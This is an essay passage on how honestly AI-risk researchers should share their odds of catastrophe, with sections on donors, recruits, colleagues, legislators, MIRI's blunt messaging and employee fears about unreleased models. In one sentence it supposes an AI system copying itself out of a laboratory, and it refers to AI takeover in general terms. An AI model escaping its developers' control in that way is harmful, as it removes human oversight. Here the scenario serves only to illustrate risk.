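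After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters who had to propose the motion gave the facts that favoured it a probability 7 percentage points higher than those who had to oppose it did. They were also 6 points more confident that the proposing side would win in other debates, but the two sides hardly differed in how they gave to charity. Hearing an hour of opposing arguments didn't bring them together. After the debate, the gap on facts was 5 points and the gap in confidence was 8, though neither change was clearly more than chance. The proposers now gave slightly more to charities on their side. The next day, the gap on facts was still about 80% as large as it had been straight after the debate.

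These effects are modest. The gap on facts before the debate was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the average effect across all three measures was roughly a fifth of what laboratory studies had found. The 7-point gap is between two opposed sides, so each side had probably moved only three or four points from where a neutral person would stand. But the gap on facts stayed about the same when Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros at the online competitions. More experienced debaters showed less than half the gap of the others on facts, but their gap in confidence was no smaller. The judges, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the effect and overestimated it on facts.

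Part of the explanation is that people look harder for arguments on their own side. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their side than for the other, and didn't fully allow for this when they judged the case. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found a similar bias among law students. Within 40 minutes of being assigned a side, they favoured it when predicting the result of the case. Reminding them that prediction calls for more neutrality than advocacy does didn't help.

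The bias may also help people persuade others. Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which people became more confident about their own test results when they heard that they could earn money by persuading others. The added confidence made them more persuasive. At the competitions, debaters whose beliefs matched their side got slightly higher marks, though the evidence for this was weak.

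Self-persuasion is a problem for the view that an honest speaker only has to believe what she says. A campaigner who repeated "We will get through this" for a year might come to believe it and stop lying, but her audience would be no better informed. The researcher is more likely to change her mind about how much her law would help, since she would argue for it every day. Her 97% may also have drifted upward if she has spent years explaining to people why AI is dangerous. The estimate of someone who has spent those years explaining why a company's models are safe may have drifted downward.

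Nobody has measured how far such drift goes over a career. The debaters argued for a side they hadn't chosen, and the study followed them only until the next day. The researcher would choose her side and defend it for years, so she could drift much further, though the drift could also level off early. Reminders and prizes for accuracy did little in these experiments, but the judges, who had no side to argue, gave somewhat more accurate answers than the debaters. She could ask a colleague who isn't campaigning to estimate how much the law would lower the risk, and use that estimate in public instead of her own.

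## Who should be told the odds

The researcher can campaign honestly without mentioning her 3%, but she may still have a duty to disclose it to some of the people who rely on her.

She can't owe it to everyone. Leahy and Gabe want all progress towards human-level AI to stop. In *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023), they argue that people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others. One reader, who takes iron supplements once a week, objected that new acquaintances presumably assume otherwise, and that not mentioning the supplements in a short conversation is hardly a lie. The reader then asked when somebody has a duty to speak.

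Plausibly, the researcher owes a person the figure if they are relying on her for it and it would change a decision that is theirs to make. Nobody bases a decision on whether a stranger takes iron tablets. But a donor about to write the researcher a large cheque is making a decision of this kind, and so is a student about to leave medical school to join her.

### Funders, and founders who expected to fail

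A founder can admit to bad odds and still raise money. When Jeff Bezos was raising the first million dollars for Amazon in 1995, he told potential investors that there was a 70% chance they would lose their money. Smith (2026), in *‘I had to take 60 meetings’*, quotes him confirming this and adding that he had probably understated the risk. Forty of the sixty people he met refused, and about twenty invested roughly $50,000 each. According to an extract from *The Everything Store* in Outlook Business, he gave his parents the same figure because he wanted to be able to come home for Thanksgiving if the company failed. These accounts rely on memories of private conversations, and people seldom ask founders of failed companies what they told their investors.

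Elon Musk gave Tesla a 10% chance of success when he started out. Fortune (2016) reports that he wanted to supply 99% of an early funding round himself so that he wouldn't lose investors' and friends' money. He gave SpaceX less than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). He made both remarks years later, and neither report says that he told early backers these odds. The 2026 article also says that the group behind Tesla thought it "probably as likely to fail as not", so a backer who asked around might have heard 10% from one person and about 50% from another.

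Bezos's investors needed to know the chance of failure because a failed company would pay them nothing. The nearest equivalent for the researcher's donor is the 80% chance that her test won't work. But a donor who hears only that figure may assume that a working test would solve the problem, when the researcher thinks catastrophe is 95% likely even then. If the donor hears only "3%" instead, the money may go to an unrelated charity. The donor is paying for a half-percentage-point increase in humanity's chance of survival, and should compare that with what the same money could do elsewhere.

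Her 97% estimate matters more for deciding *when* to give. A foundation that spreads its spending evenly over twenty years will have spent only half its money after ten years. If she expects catastrophe within ten years, she should say so before the foundation settles on that plan.

If a donor asks her whether the project will work, she could answer, "Probably not. I think the test has a one in five chance of working, and I expect a catastrophe even if it does. But I think a working test would improve our chances a little, and I can show you why." She should say this before accepting a large gift, even if the donor doesn't ask. Someone who puts five pounds in a collection bucket only needs to know what the money is for.

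### Recruits

A donor can fund ten projects and accept nine failures, but a recruit has only one career. Musk could protect his friends by risking his own money instead of theirs. The researcher can't take on the medical student's risk in a similar way, because the student himself will lose the years if the work fails.

He has to decide whether to join her and how to live if he does. The first decision depends mostly on how much difference he would make. The second depends on the odds of catastrophe, which could affect whether he pays into a pension, finishes his degree or has children soon. If she tells him only that the work is important, he may assume that she expects it to succeed and plan for a long retirement.

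If he asks whether she thinks people will survive, she could say, "I don't. I'd put the chance at a few per cent. Most people in the field would give you a higher number, so talk to some of them before you decide." She needn't tell him this the first time they meet, but she should before he gives up his place at medical school. She should also tell him what she thinks he could contribute.

### Colleagues, and two kinds of odds

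Colleagues use each other's odds to choose projects and to correct their own estimates, so they need to know where a figure comes from. Suppose the researcher's own model of the problem gives survival a 1% chance. This is what she would believe if she had never heard anybody else's estimate. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that colleagues who put survival at 40% understand the problem better than she does. Her odds, all things considered, are then

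0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%,

or about 3%. Two thirds of that comes from the possibility that she is wrong and her colleagues are right. If she gave their view a weight of 20%, her figure would be 8.8%, and a colleague might reasonably ask why she gives it so little.

The 3% is what she would bet on, so she should give it to anyone who will act on her word alone, such as the student. Colleagues who are combining several people's estimates need the 1% as well. Suppose two researchers have models that put survival at 2% and 40%, and each defers to the other enough to report the midpoint, 21%. A third person who hears two matching figures may think the question is nearly settled, even though the models' estimates differ by a factor of twenty. A minister who consults five experts could be misled in the same way, and should ask each for both numbers.

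Counting copied estimates as independent evidence makes people overconfident. Suppose somebody starts at even odds of catastrophe and doubles them for each pessimist they hear. After ten pessimists, the odds are 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If nine of the ten got their opinion from the tenth, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67%. This seems a real danger in a small field where everybody reads the same posts. A researcher can reduce it by asking newcomers to write down their own estimates before she tells them hers.

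### Legislators and the public

A single p(doom) does little to help a legislator choose between laws. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay gave more useful figures, though without considering them carefully. The commenter put the chance of doom at 35% overall, 25% if the US president ordered a pause in scaling up AI models in 2024, 5% if the law created a good regulator that year, and 3% if countries jointly halted all AI progress for at least ten years, starting with hardware. On these figures, the regulator would remove three times as much risk as the pause.

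The commenter warned that the figures partly reflect what else would probably be true in a world that adopted each policy. Suppose careful governments face a 15% risk without a certain law and 5% with it, while careless governments face 55% and never pass it. Anyone who compares 5% with 55% will credit the law with cutting the risk by fifty percentage points, when it cut it by only ten. The researcher should therefore tell legislators how much a law would change the risk, which may be much less than her own estimate of the risk would fall if she learned that the law had passed.

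She thinks her own law, which requires outside testing before release, would lower the risk from 97% to 96%. If she also thinks an international halt would lower it to 60%, she should say so, even if she considers a halt politically impossible this year, because legislators should be the ones to decide what to attempt.

Legislators sometimes ask for the odds directly. At a Senate hearing, Senator Peters asked Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how great a risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny answered "I don't know", said the question was really difficult, and recommended audits, outside tests and closer tracking of computing power. One commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay thought this was a poor summary of what Matheny believed, while another thought that calling it a lie was a stretch. It is hard to judge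 who was right without knowing his actual estimate. The researcher would mislead the senator if she said only "I don't know", because he would be asking for her judgement and she has one. She could say that nobody can measure the risk, that she thinks catastrophe is very likely on the present course, and that many of her colleagues give odds that are much lower but still higher than almost any of them would accept for a flight.

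Most voters rely on her less, and their decisions are smaller. She doesn't have to print 97% on every leaflet, but she shouldn't dodge the question on television.

A pessimist in politics may be more tempted to understate the danger than to overstate hope. A speaker at a rally who says that AI could kill everyone but that the movement is going to win may be overstating hope while describing the danger accurately. An adviser who fears an AI takeover but talks to officials only about bioweapons is understating the danger. Another commenter on the essay thinks that many advisers in Washington do this because they expect to lose credibility if they mention takeover, though they believe in the bioweapons risk too. The commenter would call it lying only if they played down takeover when asked directly. But leaving takeover out can still change a decision, because an official who has heard only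 about bioweapons may pay for better screening of DNA orders, which won't stop an AI system that copies itself out of a laboratory.

### The case for candour

The imaginary questioner in Yudkowsky's 2022 post proposes lying about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and gather resources. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they couldn't coordinate even with each other. If an unexpected chance of survival then appeared, they would need the people they had deceived to act on it, and those people would have no reason to believe them. This is a strong argument against false reassurance but a weaker one against silence. Yudkowsky himself didn't force the odds on anyone, since the joke at the end of the post let frightened readers keep believing there was plenty of time.

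Leahy and Gabe object to silence. They say people often told them they were in the minority, because most of the AI safety community seemed to accept that companies could keep scaling. Yet they say many members of that community privately believed that a saner world would stop. Such silence can sustain itself. If each of fifty advisers will speak out only after ten others have, none of them will, even though all fifty agree.

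The essay's critics made two good points. One commenter would press a button that stopped AI progress for fifty years, but didn't think experts should have to call for a pause. The commenter compared this to climate change, where scientists helped by saying the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse an end to economic growth did harm. The researcher can have a duty to tell people her odds without having a duty to support a particular policy. Another commenter objected to the essay's phrase "lying for personal gain". Many of the accused wanted influence to prevent a catastrophe, so the phrase would predictably lead readers to believe something false, which the essay itself defines as lying.

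MIRI chose to be blunt in its 2024 communications strategy, which aims at a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. It says that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public, which leaves room for somebody to be candid. It also argues that audiences can tell when they are being manipulated, and that only the full message could persuade governments to take such drastic action. MIRI accepts that officials may discount what it says or stop inviting it for a while. The first reason supports bluntness from only some organisations, because it would no longer apply if all of them were blunt.

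In 2025, Soares urged individuals to speak openly about AI danger in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest claim any of them made was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. In reply, the official expressed more worry about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

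Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares instead concluded that the bill was too timid to make sense, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and politicians can tell when a request doesn't match the belief behind it. He admits the veto fits both explanations.

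His better evidence comes from seeking endorsements for the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately wouldn't do so in public. This suggests that blunt talk offends fewer people than advisers fear, but it is little evidence that it changes votes.

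### The case for reserve

Hearing the odds can distress people who never asked for them. A fourteen-year-old who reads that everyone will probably be dead within ten years can do very little about it. Patients can decline to hear a prognosis, and the researcher can likewise ask the medical student whether he wants her estimate before she gives it. A legislator has less right to remain ignorant. But distress is only a reason to choose the moment and the words carefully, and it doesn't justify telling someone who asks that things will be fine.

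Advocates can also damage their own credibility and that of others. The commenter who described the advisers in Washington thinks a few unprepared enthusiasts can spoil a good proposal. In this account, congressional staff listen politely, laugh about it later, and dismiss the same idea when a respected think tank brings it to them six months afterwards. The commenter had also heard, second hand, of somebody who lost standing after admitting to fearing an AI takeover. That anecdote points the opposite way from Soares's dinner, and neither is much evidence of how a typical official would react.

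In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash. He writes that they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Amodei runs a company that such measures would restrict, but his advice to be sober and realistic is sensible. Soares partly agrees, since by courage he means saying what one believes, not sounding arrogant. Even blunt organisations such as MIRI worry about this. A new employee writes in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that respectability may be overrated "but credibility is not", and that this concern has limited how much MIRI publishes.

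The researcher could also lose credibility by being wrong. If people are alive and in charge of their societies in 2060, they should trust her judgement less, because a rival who had put survival at 90% would have given that outcome thirty times more probability than she did. She should accept that risk, because she could avoid it only by never making a claim that later events could count against.

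She can more easily avoid false precision by saying "well under 10%" instead of "3%", which would suggest that she had measured something. The student would make almost the same choice at 6%. But vague words can also mislead, since "there are serious risks" could describe a 97% chance of catastrophe or a 1% chance. Telling people that catastrophe is certain may make it more likely, so she should always say what could still improve the odds.

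### "You will be OK"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* to comfort young people who were frightened of AI. It argues that if doom has a probability X that is beyond your control, you should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X, much as Americans and Russians went about their lives during the Cold War despite the risk of nuclear war. Because many readers objected to the title, Barak added a note on 1 January 2026 explaining that he didn't mean that every reader would be OK, or that anyone could rule out a catastrophe.

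He was predicting that AI would most likely improve nearly everyone's life enormously and that many, probably most, of his young readers were well placed to do well. He was also proposing that people live from day to day on the working hypothesis that they will be OK, whatever the odds. He conceded that a more accurate title would have said that he *believes* they will most likely be OK and should in any case spend most of their time acting as if they will, but he kept the shorter title.

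"You will be OK" sounds like a promise rather than a prediction to believe or a hypothesis to accept. Barak was sincere about his prediction, but a twenty-year-old who saw only the title would come away more confident than Barak was. The researcher couldn't make the prediction, though she could recommend the hypothesis for some purposes. One reader suggested the title "act like you will be OK", which the researcher could honestly say to the student.

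The advice would still be imperfect at her odds. Even when people can't affect whether a catastrophe happens, they can affect how good their lives are before it. Someone with a 97% chance of dying within ten years shouldn't postpone everything she enjoys until she retires, as she might if she planned only for the other 3%. Barak's argument works better at the much lower odds he seems to have in mind. Another reader pointed out that people wear seat belts and avoid smoking because of dangers with odds far below 50%. Barak agreed that people should take sensible precautions where they have some control.

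The most persistent critic said the uncertainty itself was the problem, because experts as distinguished as Barak make wildly different predictions and a young person who can't judge between them doesn't know what to prepare for. Barak acknowledged that he had addressed only some of people's worries. A list of choices that make sense under several futures might have helped these readers more than his forecast did.

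### What AI company employees say about their models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios in November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Multiple employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first.

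OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still to come, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed training a recent model in order to improve security. In the quoted responses, neither company denied that employees have these doubts or said how many do.

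The two dozen sources are not a representative sample, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, went further and said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, the executives may be less out of touch than their staff believe, though Marks may have meant senior researchers rather than executives. Company leaders had already warned the public in general terms that development was moving too fast. The Axios report added some of their employees' views on particular models that outsiders couldn't examine.

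Bezos's investors could hear the odds and decline to invest. People outside an AI company can't opt out of the danger from its models, so they have a stronger claim to know the odds than investors do. Employees may have promised to keep technical details secret, and some of those details could help criminals. But an employee can keep that promise and still say, "I work on these systems, and I don't think we know how to release them safely."

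This would be especially useful to legislators. The employees were also debating whether the companies should keep their best models for internal use, and the researcher's law would apply only to models that companies release. A legislator who didn't know about that debate might vote for her law and leave the most dangerous models untested.
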